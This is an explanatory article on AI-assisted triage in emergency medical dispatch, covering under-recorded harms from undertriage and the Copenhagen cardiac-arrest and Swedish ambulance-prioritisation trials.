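# AI triage in emergency dispatch and the harms that go unrecorded

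## How emergency calls are ranked and where the record stops

In emergency medical dispatch, a dispatcher answers calls to a number such as 999, 112 or 911, judges by telephone how ill the patient is, and decides what help to send. (Some centres split the job between a call-taker, who speaks to the caller, and a colleague who assigns the vehicles; "dispatcher" here covers both.) Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need help, and dispatchers do it without seeing them. *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports that in Singapore fewer than one caller in ten was the patient and call staff had one minute to decide. The same service had 84 ambulances for more than 190,000 calls a year, or about six calls per ambulance per day. Calls do not arrive evenly spaced, and a crew on its way to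 one patient cannot go to another, so dispatchers have to rank the calls.

Ambulance services have begun to use artificial intelligence to check calls for signs of cardiac arrest, rank waiting patients, suggest which callers could speak to a nurse instead of being sent an ambulance, or answer the phone. Like dispatchers, these programs sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how ill a patient is. A crew can discover an overestimate when it reaches the patient, but an underestimate may well go unnoticed because the service that took the call may have no further contact with the patient.

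### One call, from pick-up to outcome

Ruth, an invented caller aged 58, rings 999 from an English town at nine in the evening because her upper back aches and she feels sick and unusually tired. The dispatcher, who is trained but has no clinical qualification, reads questions from a screen. In half of England's ambulance services, and on the NHS 111 line for less urgent problems, the questions come from software called NHS Pathways. It supports more than 15 million assessments a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*.

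NHS Pathways' *How it works* explains the order of the questions. The first ones cover consciousness, breathing, choking and fits, along with conditions that callers often name correctly for themselves, such as a stroke. A sufficiently serious answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Ruth is awake and breathing normally, and has not considered that her heart might be the problem, so the dispatcher moves to a picture of the body and selects her back, where her main symptom is. From then on, each answer determines the next question. Because the more serious possibilities come early, a long interview generally means milder symptoms. The interview ends when the software recommends a level of care and a time frame, or when the dispatcher hands the call to a clinician, who has a further set of questions.

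Suppose a clinician rings Ruth back, suspects a strained muscle and a stomach bug, and advises rest, painkillers and another call if she gets worse. No ambulance is sent. This is a diversion: sending a caller to a nurse, a clinic or self-care instead of dispatching an ambulance at once. English statistics call the telephone-only kind "hear and treat". It made up 17% of outcomes in June 2025, according to *National Ambulance Data Full Data to June 2025* (Association of Ambulance Chief Executives, 2025). *Quarterly National Ambulance Data Report* (Hearnshaw, 2026) found that the share was still increasing in December 2025, while the share of patients taken to hospital fell. American centres do something similar. CONFIRE (2025), a Californian dispatch centre, tracks how many eligible 911 callers it transfers to a nurse line each month.

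If Ruth had mentioned chest pain, a crew would probably have examined her and driven her to hospital, where doctors would have made a diagnosis. There would then be crew notes and a hospital file in addition to the dispatcher's log, which is the only record of her evening.

### Questions written in advance

NHS Pathways is a rule-based protocol, in which experts decide beforehand which answers lead to which priority. The best-known protocol of this type is the Medical Priority Dispatch System. Its publisher's medical, police and fire protocols had reached 2,025 centres in 59 countries, according to IAED Journal's *Localized Approach*. The dispatcher chooses a chief complaint, reads out scripted questions, and arrives at a code on one of six levels. *The Principles of Emergency Medical Dispatch*, by Clawson and Dernocoeur, lists these from most to least urgent as Echo, Delta, Charlie, Bravo,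 Alpha and Omega. The level names are the same everywhere, but the response to each code is a local decision, so an Alpha call may get an ambulance immediately in one place and wait in a queue in another. A service needs a document such as ICEMA's *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), a Californian policy, to determine which vehicles to send for each code.

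Nordic and other European countries mostly use criteria-based dispatch, in which the dispatcher has guidelines but relies on experience to conduct the interview (Bohm and Kurland, 2018, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*). But the families overlap. Finland's current software, for example, puts mandatory questions on the screen and generates the priority automatically. Priorities A and B mean lights and siren, C means a crew within 30 minutes, D means a crew within two hours, and a further category means no crew.

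A low level on these scales does not always mean low danger. The American study *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) compared dispatch codes with the urgent treatment patients later needed and with what happened to them in emergency departments. The levels generally tracked urgency, but seven of 32 Alpha protocols and three of 17 Omega protocols met the study's criteria for being unsafe to hold in a queue.

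### Four jobs for AI

A machine-learning model ranks calls using statistical patterns learned from past calls, rather than a protocol written by a committee. Services and researchers have used such models at four points in the pathway.

One job of the software is to flag a condition. It transcribes the call as it happens, estimates the chance of a condition such as cardiac arrest, and shows the dispatcher a prompt, which is an on-screen message with its suggestion. The dispatcher can follow the prompt or not, and compliance is the share of cases in which dispatchers follow it. Most of the research has been on this job. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies from 2021 to August 2026 and places 11 of them under recognising or classifying patients, with cardiac arrest the most common single condition.

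AI can also rank patients whom dispatchers have judged able to wait. When several low-priority calls are open and one ambulance comes free, a model scores each patient's risk from the dispatcher's notes and the answers to the protocol questions, and the dispatcher sees who scores highest.

AI can also suggest diverting a caller to a nurse or a clinic if it estimates that the caller would do as well there. The closest match in the review is a pair of models that predict, among other things, whether a call falls under the emergency system's jurisdiction. Finally, an AI system can answer the call, ask the questions, and either handle the matter itself or pass it to a person. Lee and colleagues list automated call-taking among the possible uses of large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, but the studies they found tested such conversations only with simulated callers.

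The evidence is thin. Only two of the 18 studies were randomised trials, and none of the 11 that built a new model tested it on data from an independent population. Accuracy figures also do not show how likely an error is to be noticed. If the software misses a cardiac arrest, a dispatcher is still on the line and a crew is often already on its way, so the miss tends to come to light within minutes. If it wrongly diverts a call, the crew who would have noticed the mistake is never sent.

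### Overtriage and undertriage

Overtriage means ranking a call as more urgent than it is, and undertriage means ranking it as less urgent. Counting either error requires a second assessment of the patient, usually the ambulance crew's. In *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*, Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues (2023) compared the dispatcher's priority with the crew's assessment for the 6,416 dispatches around Tampere, Finland, in August 2021 in which a crew met the patient.

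| | Crew: urgent | Crew: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Dispatcher: urgent** | 688 (correct) | 1,653 (overtriage) |
| **Dispatcher: not urgent** | 126 (undertriage) | 3,949 (correct) |

Dispatchers overtriaged 71% of the urgent dispatches and undertriaged 3% of the non-urgent ones. Salminen and colleagues conclude that non-urgent missions can safely wait. The 3% looks less reassuring given that, of the 814 patients crews judged urgent, dispatchers had ranked 126, or 15%, as non-urgent.

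Crews recorded all 1,653 cases of overtriage after arriving with lights and siren and finding a patient who was not very ill. They could record the 126 cases of undertriage only because they still went, though more slowly. The table omits callers to whom the Finnish dispatchers sent nobody and missions that ended before a crew met the patient.

Even a patient who dies can be misclassified. The Finnish criteria relied first on the paramedic's assessment of urgency. Without one, they counted a death after an urgent dispatch as urgent and a person found dead at the scene of a non-urgent dispatch as non-urgent. This is reasonable when a neighbour discovers a body days later, because speed no longer matters. But if a patient died during the wait, the same rule would count the low-priority decision as correct.

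Rates from other countries vary widely. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) found 78% overtriage and 4.6% undertriage in Switzerland. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) found 26.4% and 22.9% in Sweden. Wang and colleagues give about 47% and 6% for Singapore. Part of the variation comes from how overtriage is calculated. The Swiss and Finnish studies calculate it as a share of urgent dispatches, while the Swedish and Singaporean studies calculate it as a share of all calls. By the Swedish method, Finland's 71% becomes 26%, the same as Sweden's. Bohm and Kurland, who reviewed 18 earlier studies, found no agreed standard and rated the overall evidence on dispatch accuracy as low to very low. They also noted that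 the studies of cardiac arrest and stroke measured accuracy among patients whom crews or hospitals had already identified, rather than among all callers.

### When nobody records the outcome

Two days after Ruth's call, her daughter drives her to hospital, where doctors find that she has had a heart attack. She dies within the week. The hospital has her diagnosis and the register of deaths has the date she died, but nobody has linked either to the ambulance service's record of her call, which closed with advice to rest.

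Record linkage can close this gap by matching calls to hospital, death or disease registers to learn what happened to the callers. England's data agency, NHS Digital, proposed this for its own triage software in its *Data Provision Notice for NHS 111 Pathways NHS Number Collection* (2017). The notice describes a database with every question and answer from each call but, in most cases, nothing on what became of the patient. The system was "deemed to be clinically safe", but the agency conceded that, without outcomes, nobody could tell how effectively it directed people. It proposed adding one field, the patient's NHS number, which call centres already had for most calls.

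Linkage has been slower for ambulances. A paramedic writing for the Health Foundation, a British charity, said crews learned nothing about their patients after handing them over at the hospital. Nuffield Trust's *Will linked data finally show us what happens after the ambulance arrives* reported that crews could not routinely capture NHS numbers, but that researchers could get round this by matching on the dispatch number and crew details. That method would not work for Ruth, who never had a crew. England now has a national data set with a daily feed from ambulance services' dispatch systems, but NHS England's *Ambulance Data Set (ADS) data product* states that, as of February 2026, work on the other half, the crews' patient records, is paused. The official outcome figures, such as *Ambulance Quality Indicators Clinical Outcomes for April 2026*, cover cardiac arrest, heart attack, stroke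 and falls, but only for patients whom an ambulance attended, so Ruth would be missing from them even though she had a heart attack.

In the United States the national record begins later in the call. NEMSIS's *National EMS Data Report 2024* (2025) describes the federal database as a registry of activations, meaning events that set an ambulance response in motion. It held 60.3 million of them for 2024. A caller who goes straight to a nurse line, with no unit activated, has no entry. Even when a unit is activated, ambulance services rarely receive electronic notice of the hospital's findings, according to NEMSIS's *Interoperability*. Miller, Lincoln and Brown (2021), in *Development of a Binary End-of-Event Outcome Indicator*, found hospital outcomes for under 2% of events in the research version of the database. Washington State (2022) could not report two of its performance measures because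 the hospital outcome field was largely empty. MedCity News (2025) reported that records with a hospital outcome rose from 300,000 in 2022 to 1.2 million in 2024. That is still about 2% of the activations for 2024, though many activations involve no patient or no hospital.

When researchers link call records to patient outcomes, they can count the callers who got no ambulance and later died or became seriously ill. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance*, traced 12,653 adults who rang 999 in Yorkshire with suspected COVID-19 between April and June 2020. About 2,000 of them got no ambulance, and 70 of those died or needed organ support within 30 days. Those 70 were 5% of all the callers in the group who died or needed organ support. In *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected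 COVID-19*, which covered the NHS 111 line, 310 of the 1,200 callers who died or needed organ support (26%) had been advised to look after themselves or seek non-urgent care. More than 24,000 callers got that advice, so about 1% of them died or needed organ support, compared with 3.5% of the Yorkshire callers who got no ambulance.

### When no record could show it

The data do not show that the 70 cases in Yorkshire were errors that seriously harmed someone, and better data of the same kind would not show it either.

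Even if the service links Ruth's call to her death, it can't tell whether an ambulance at twenty past nine would have saved her. A crew might have taken a heart tracing, seen the trouble and got her to a specialist in time. The artery might have closed only the next day, in which case the crew would have found nothing and left her at home. Or the damage might already have been past repair when she picked up the phone. All three possibilities fit the same log, hospital file and death certificate. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same caller under a different response, because Ruth lived through that evening only once. Studies of many callers can estimate how much a faster response helps on average, but not what it would have done for her.

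The two gaps often occur together and are easy to confuse. A missing outcome is a record-keeping fault, but the decision to send nobody also helps determine whose outcome is missing, a problem statisticians call selective labels. The missing counterfactual remains even when the records are complete, and it also affects patients who did get an ambulance. Dami and colleagues judged dispatchers by the crew's findings rather than the hospital's because time and treatment on the way change the patient's condition. A patient who arrives at the hospital in good condition may not have needed the emergency response, or may have been helped by it.

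When ambulances are scarce, Ruth's counterfactual has to include a second patient. If the only ambulance free at twenty past nine went to a 70-year-old man with chest pain across town, sending it to Ruth would have made him wait. A service can't avoid this problem by treating every call as urgent. In Yorkshire, an ambulance went to 84% of the callers with suspected COVID-19, and in 4,230 cases, a third of the whole group, the patient neither went to hospital nor deteriorated. Salminen and colleagues complain that in Finland, urgent runs to non-urgent patients leave fewer crews for urgent ones. An honest account of the harm from Ruth's low priority would therefore have to subtract whatever benefit the man with chest pain got from it, which is also counterfactual.

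## Copenhagen: an AI that listens for cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient collapses. Without resuscitation the chance of survival falls by about 10% a minute, as Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues write in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), so an ambulance that takes ten minutes may come too late. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions in the meantime. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, each get only 10 to 20 cardiac arrest calls a year, and they were missing about a quarter of arrests.

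### From speech to alert

Copenhagen's emergency service worked with Corti, a Danish company whose software Seattle has also used, on a program that analyzes every call to the 112 line. One model transcribes the call, and a second uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. The program updates the estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. The probability rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and rises again if the caller then mentions blue lips. If it crosses a threshold that the developers set in advance, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

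The alert comes with no reasons, and the screen never displays a message that an arrest is unlikely. If dispatchers follow the alert, they immediately send an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor on board.

An earlier version also used background sound. Patients often gasp for a while after their heart stops, which is a useful sign of cardiac arrest, but the software confused the gasps with passing buses and scraping chairs, so the developers discarded background noise. The current program uses only the words the dispatcher hears, and it works only in Danish.

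Corti and the emergency service first tried the software on old recordings. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, used 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of them about cardiac arrests. Sensitivity, the share of arrests recognised, was 84.1% for the software and 72.5% for the dispatchers. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the software and 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

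Those averages don't show how often the software and the dispatchers missed the same arrests. Dispatchers had missed 253 arrests, and the software flagged 117 of them, fewer than half. The software missed 146, and dispatchers had recognised only 10 of those. Neither recognised the other 136, which were 15% of all the arrests.

### The trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested what dispatchers do with an alert, which old recordings can't show. They ran a randomised trial on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The service received 226,130 calls in that time, but the model processed only 169,049 because its servers were too small and kept going down. It flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial.

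For each eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the system showed or suppressed the alert. The researchers then looked up every call in the national cardiac arrest registry. They excluded false alerts, repeat calls about the same incident, calls where somebody had already started resuscitation, and a few other types, which left 654 real arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert suppressed (336 arrests) |
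|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The P value for recognition, the main outcome, was .15, which means that if the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 15% of the time.

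This result leaves open whether the alerts improved recognition. Blomberg and colleagues sized the trial assuming a 10-point difference, roughly the gap between software and dispatchers in the 2014 recordings. But that gap covered all arrests, while the trial included only those the software had flagged. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these, so recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points, even if every dispatcher had followed every alert. The trial was therefore designed to detect a larger effect than was possible. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts in the table runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have prevented most of the missed arrests or none of them.

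### Why four out of five alerts were false

The researchers also compared the software with the dispatchers across all 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 arrests. The software identified 85.0% of the arrests (its sensitivity), and the dispatchers identified 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the software's alerts were for real arrests (its positive predictive value), compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

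The 17.8% figure is low almost entirely because cardiac arrests are rare. The calculation uses the 1,110 arrests, the 85.0% sensitivity and a specificity of 97.4%, meaning that the software correctly raised no alert on 97.4% of the calls that were not about an arrest.

- It flagged 85.0% of 1,110 arrests, which is about 944.
- There were 169,049 − 1,110 = 167,939 other calls, and it wrongly flagged 2.6% of them, which is about 4,366.
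- Of the 5,310 alerts that this makes, 944 were real, and 944 / 5,310 = 17.8%.

(The total differs somewhat from the trial's own count of flagged calls.) There were about 151 calls without an arrest for every call with one, so even a small error rate on those calls produced more false alarms than correct alerts. If one call in ten had been an arrest, 78% of the software's alerts would have been correct at the same error rates. The dispatchers did better because their specificity was 99.6%, which was 2.2 percentage points higher than the software's. As a result, the software raised six or seven false alarms for each one of theirs.

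Raising the alert threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed more arrests. The Copenhagen team favoured sensitivity because they considered a missed arrest much more harmful than a false alert. Zicari and colleagues, an outside team of ethicists, lawyers, doctors and engineers, assessed the software with two of the trial's authors and found no justification for the particular balance chosen.

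### A registry that does not depend on the dispatcher

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which calls were really about an arrest. In Denmark, ambulance crews report to the registry every case in which they or a bystander attempted resuscitation, and the researchers matched these cases to the calls by personal identification number. If a dispatcher mistakes an arrest for a faint and sends an ordinary ambulance, the case still enters the registry when the crew finds no pulse and starts resuscitation. The label, meaning the recorded true outcome, therefore exists whatever the dispatcher decided. Ruth's case had no such label, because the ambulance service never learned about her heart attack.

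The registry is an imperfect label because it contains only people whom somebody tried to resuscitate. In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) had auditors review the software's errors and found that 13% of the false alerts concerned people who already showed irreversible signs of death. The software was in a sense right that their hearts had stopped, but they were beyond saving, so nobody tried to resuscitate them and they weren't entered in the registry.

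The registry's rule, like the Finnish criteria for patients found dead, could leave out patients who died because help came too late, since a crew that found a body would not attempt resuscitation. This can't happen often in Copenhagen, where a collapsed patient normally gets an ambulance quickly. The omission would matter much more for conditions where the usual mistake is to send nobody.

### The arrests and callers outside the trial

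By the same calculation, the software missed about 166 arrests while the trial ran. The trial included none of them, because the software had produced no alert to show or suppress.

In the 2023 audit, callers described a completely different condition in 31% of such calls and said that the patient was breathing normally in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. All three would also mislead a dispatcher, which fits the overlap in the 2014 recordings. Zicari and colleagues report that in the trial humans and AI "missed the same patients", though the AI missed fewer. The AI relies on the same words as the dispatcher, so it is a poor check when those words are wrong.

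The trial also can't show whether the absence of an alert does any harm. During the trial, dispatchers knew that the system was suppressing about half of the alerts, so they could infer very little from a blank screen. The service put the software into regular use in autumn 2020, and since then a blank screen has meant that either the estimate is below the threshold or the server is down. A dispatcher who half suspects an arrest might take it as reassurance and ask one fewer question. To test this, researchers would have to switch the whole system on and off for different shifts or dispatchers, then use the registry to count all arrests, flagged or not.

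The false alerts were missing too, because the researchers removed all 4,283 of them after randomisation. This makes sense for measuring how often dispatchers recognise an arrest, since these calls involved none. However, it excluded every patient whom the alert could have harmed but not helped.

The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert. In 2,764 of the false alerts, the service had sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway, which suggests that many of these patients sounded very ill. The other 1,519 got a lesser response. If dispatchers had followed every alert, the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968, and dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests. That is 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and about three a day across the region, even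 with a quarter of all calls unprocessed.

Whether this is a good trade depends on who would have waited. They would probably have been callers further down the queue who were not in cardiac arrest, but nobody measured how much longer they would have waited or what would have happened to them. The benefit is also uncertain because the trial didn't track whether patients survived. The lead researcher told the assessment team that doing so would have required either several cities or about eight years. Fewer than 10% of patients generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so even with earlier recognition most of the 54 would probably have died.

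### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers were already recognising nine out of ten flagged arrests, so there was little room for improvement. The alerts also came late, as the software needed nearly a minute and a half on average to reach its threshold. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, about two seconds sooner than those who didn't see it, who took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared. In most calls the dispatcher was reaching the same conclusion as the software from the same conversation.

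Dispatchers still never recognised 22 arrests for which the alert was on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and write that in hindsight they should have provided more education. The preparation had consisted of one-hour sessions at four staff meetings and a pilot month in which all alerts were visible.

More training might help, but the dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical. The service had about 65 of them, and the trial displayed 2,581 alerts over 16 months, so an average dispatcher would have seen about 40, of which 33 were false. Dispatchers seem to have learned from experience that the alert was usually wrong, and because it came without reasons, they could not tell when it was right. Alert fatigue, which Zicari and colleagues raise as a possibility, seems less likely, because it usually means that people stop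 reacting to constant warnings, and an average dispatcher saw only about one alert every twelve days.

Dispatchers also had little chance to find out when they were wrong, because Copenhagen had no structured way for ambulance crews to report back to them. The researchers learned from the registry, months later, that a dispatcher had ignored a correct alert, but that dispatcher would not routinely hear about it.

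Zicari and colleagues discuss a more drastic solution: requiring dispatchers to follow every alert. The argument for it is that a missed cardiac arrest is equally bad for the patient whether a human or a machine misses it, and the machine misses fewer. They weigh this against the loss of human control and responsibility. A further objection is that the comparison counts only arrests. Under a compulsory rule, the 1,519 extra responses would actually happen, and the registry would not record the harm to people waiting behind them.

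The trial may have understated the benefit of the alerts because the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. They may have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have raised the control group's 90.5%.

### Later studies of cardiac arrest and stroke

Nobody appears to have repeated the Copenhagen trial. The review by Lee and colleagues includes 11 studies on recognising or classifying patients. The Copenhagen study is the only randomised trial among them, and the other ten were retrospective. Lee and colleagues rated the trial as raising some concerns about bias.

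In the closest follow-up, a Swedish study, Byrsell and colleagues found that software recognised 86% of cardiac arrests, at a median of 72 seconds against 94 for dispatchers, according to the same review. This lead is larger than in Copenhagen, but the study again compared when the software and the dispatchers each reached a conclusion, and the Copenhagen trial showed how little of such a lead can remain when dispatchers use the software in their work. Lee and colleagues considered both the Swedish study and the 2023 Copenhagen audit at high risk of bias.

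Stroke looks like a better opportunity, because dispatchers are worse at recognising it. Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, trained a model on more than 1.5 million Copenhagen calls and tested it on 344,030 calls made in 2021 to the city's non-emergency medical helpline. The model recognised 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers. It also had fewer false positives, with a positive predictive value of 24.9% against 17.1%. The software in the cardiac arrest studies had also been more sensitive than dispatchers, but it raised more false alarms.

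There are two reasons to discount this lead. The researchers found that "ambulance" influenced the model more than any other word. Helpline staff rarely send ambulances, so the word is a sign that the call-taker has already realised something is seriously wrong. Wenstrup and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to mimic the call-taker's recognition. If so, some of the strokes it detects are ones the call-taker has already recognised, and an alert would add nothing in those cases.

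The other reason is that they judged whether a call-taker had recognised a stroke by the diagnostic category recorded for the call. Norwegian researchers have tested this kind of measure. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (2026), by Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, reports from their earlier work that operators recognised 63.4% of strokes going by the codes alone, but 76.8% under a revised method that went beyond the codes. That 13-point gap is larger than the software's 10-point lead in Copenhagen. The two countries use different systems, so the correction can't be applied directly there, but some of the software's lead may come from call-takers who suspected a stroke and recorded something else.

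Later summaries have overstated the Danish result. *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls* (2025), a scoping review, describes the software as having improved stroke identification from 52.7% to 63.0%, although no call-taker in the study saw its output.

Iversen and colleagues have also built their own model for the emergency centre in Bergen. It addresses the main limitation of the Copenhagen software by combining the words of the call with the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, which the operator doesn't have. Among 14 strokes that operators had missed, the model identified six from the call alone and nine when the records were added. These numbers are far too small to rely on, as the researchers say, but the approach is promising because the extra information doesn't depend on what the caller mentions.

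Overall, the Bergen model recognised 80.6% of strokes with a specificity of 79.6%, and 54.1% of the calls it flagged were strokes. That last figure would be much lower in a real call centre, because the researchers had deliberately collected many stroke calls. Strokes made up 23% of their sample, but the true share in Bergen is roughly 1%. At that rate, 10,000 calls would include 100 strokes, and the model would flag 81 of them along with about 2,000 other calls, so only about 4% of its alerts would be real. A higher threshold would reduce the false alerts but also the number of strokes found. The researchers had not yet tuned the threshold or compared the model with operators on the same calls.

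Stroke labels are also less reliable than cardiac arrest labels. The Norwegian Stroke Registry includes only patients who were admitted to hospital and diagnosed there. If an operator mistakes a mild stroke for dizziness and the patient stays at home, the call can be labelled a non-stroke, and a model that agreed with the operator would be scored as correct.

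## Uppsala and Västmanland: choosing who gets the next ambulance

Dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland, two regions of central Sweden, have tried using AI when choosing which of several low-priority patients should get the next free ambulance. The regions have about half a million inhabitants and 32 ambulances at peak hours. At each centre, two or three nurses take the calls and set each patient's priority, and one dispatcher assigns the vehicles.

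Patients with priority 1A or 1B get an ambulance with lights and sirens. Those with 2A or 2B get one without, and may have to wait for it. The dispatcher usually keeps a vehicle in reserve for the next priority 1 call, so shortages mainly affect priority 2 patients. Nurses are meant to reassess a waiting 2A patient after 30 minutes and a 2B patient after an hour, according to Region Västmanland's *Sjukvårdens Larmcentral* (2025), a presentation by the dispatch centre.

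When an ambulance comes free and two or more of these patients are waiting, the dispatcher has to pick one. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports MADLAD, a randomised trial that tested whether AI helps dispatchers pick the sicker patient.

### Choosing what to predict

The trial's software, openTriage, was developed from a model that Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) tested on past records from Uppsala in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*. They trained it on 24,608 ambulance patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 13,595 from 2018. The model used what the nurse had recorded during the call to predict three hospital outcomes: admission, critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), and death within two days.

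The researchers measured accuracy with the concordance index. For deaths, this is the share of pairs of patients, one who died within two days and one who did not, in which the patient who died had the higher score. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.79 for deaths and the nurses' priorities scored 0.66. For hospital admission, the model scored 0.73 and the nurses' priorities scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a measure of how ill a patient is, did better than the model on deaths, at 0.85. But NEWS requires vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate, which nobody has until a crew reaches the patient.

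The comparison was somewhat unfair to the nurses, who were deciding how soon a patient needed an ambulance, not how much hospital care would follow. A severe allergic reaction needs a crew very quickly, but often needs little hospital care after the crew treats it. Spangler and colleagues also calculated the effect of letting the model alone set priorities in 2018. In the lowest priority group, the share of patients who went on to need critical care would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.0%. However, the share whom crews drove to hospital with lights and sirens, a sign that they needed an ambulance quickly, would have risen from 1.7% to 6.1%.

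Both sets of outcomes are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for something that nobody can record directly. For the trial, the researchers chose proxies closer to the need for an ambulance. The new model estimates the chance of four outcomes and combines them into one score, with these weights:

- The crew finds something abnormal when it first checks the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness (weight 4).
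- The crew drives the patient to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2).
- The crew treats the patient, for example with medication or oxygen, or alerts the hospital in advance (weight 1).
- The hospital admits the patient within 72 hours, or the patient dies within 30 days (weight 1).

The model uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It has 2,367 input variables. Of these, 1,432 are words and two-word phrases from the nurses' free-text notes, and 861 are answers to the scripted questions. The other 74 cover the type of call, the patient's age and sex, the location and the time. Unlike the Copenhagen software, the model does not process the call itself, so a symptom the nurse never asked about or wrote down can't affect the ranking.

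Getting usable data took longer than planned. *EMDAI*, a project page from the trial's Swedish funder, Vinnova, reports that the centres had to update the nurses' question system in 2019 to fix data-quality problems and then collect new data. The team also redesigned the tool after studying how the staff worked.

### What the dispatcher saw

When an ambulance came free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button. A server then randomly assigned the situation to one of two groups. In the AI group, a mark appeared next to the patient with the highest score. The mark was red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low, with the cutoff set so that about half the patients would fall under each colour. In the control group, the server calculated and stored the scores without displaying them.

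In both groups the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls, and sent the ambulance. Staff were "encouraged but not required" to follow the ranking, according to the trial's registration, which the website Syfrah reproduces.

Dispatchers were supposed to leave out cases where something other than illness would decide who got the ambulance, for example if one patient was much closer to it, was lying outdoors in the cold or already had healthcare staff present. They also left out calls received more than 30 minutes apart. The trial therefore covers a narrower decision than dispatchers usually face. During the trial, 12,650 otherwise eligible patients waited over half an hour, which typically indicates an ambulance shortage, and dispatchers entered 4,207 patients into the trial.

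### Gains over chance

The final analysis included 1,245 situations and 2,764 patients, with a median age of 77. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who had the highest NEWS when the crews took vital signs. If the patients tied, either choice counted as correct.

| How the first ambulance was assigned | Went to the patient with the highest NEWS | Gain over chance | Share of the possible gain |
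|---|---|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% | – | – |
| By dispatchers without AI | 62.5% | 6.8 points | 15% |
| By dispatchers with AI | 68.3% | 12.6 points | 28% |
| Always to the AI's top-ranked patient (estimated) | 72.2% | 16.5 points | 37% |

Random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time, and the other figures need to be compared with that baseline. It is above half, even though most situations involved two patients, because of the ties. Dispatchers were right 62.5% of the time. They were experienced and had talked to the callers, but they improved on random choice by only 6.8 percentage points out of a possible 44.3.

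Measured this way, the AI nearly doubled dispatchers' improvement over chance. In absolute terms, dispatchers using the AI chose correctly 5.8 percentage points more often, or one more time in every 17 situations, but they still sent the first ambulance to a less ill patient almost a third of the time. Spangler and colleagues suggest that telephone triage may simply be this hard. The model's limited accuracy supports them, since its concordance index in the trial ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 depending on the outcome.

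The trial's main result was an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = .047). This is the odds of a correct choice with the AI, about 2.2 to 1, divided by the odds without it, about 1.7 to 1. The control group chose correctly 62.5% of the time, so the interval corresponds to an improvement of between zero and about 11 percentage points.

The improvement was close to what the researchers had predicted. Before the trial, they simulated pairs of patients and found that the model would pick the right one 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for dispatchers in a pilot. This is encouraging, because software's lead on old records can disappear in live use, as it did in Copenhagen. But dispatchers without AI did a little worse in the trial than in the pilot, and if their true rate is nearer 65%, the AI's benefit is nearer three points than six.

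Dispatchers also decided faster with the AI. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the mark and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but a visible suggestion could plausibly shorten the discussion with the nurses. The median wait across all patients was 45 minutes in both groups.

### When dispatchers overrode the ranking

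Dispatchers who could see the scores picked the AI's top-ranked patient in 80.9% of situations, compared with 54.0% in the control group, where the scores were hidden. The mark therefore changed about 27 choices in every 100, a large influence compared with the Copenhagen alerts, but the net gain was only about six correct choices. The other changes either made no difference or cancelled out, because some corrected a wrong choice and others replaced a right choice with a wrong one.

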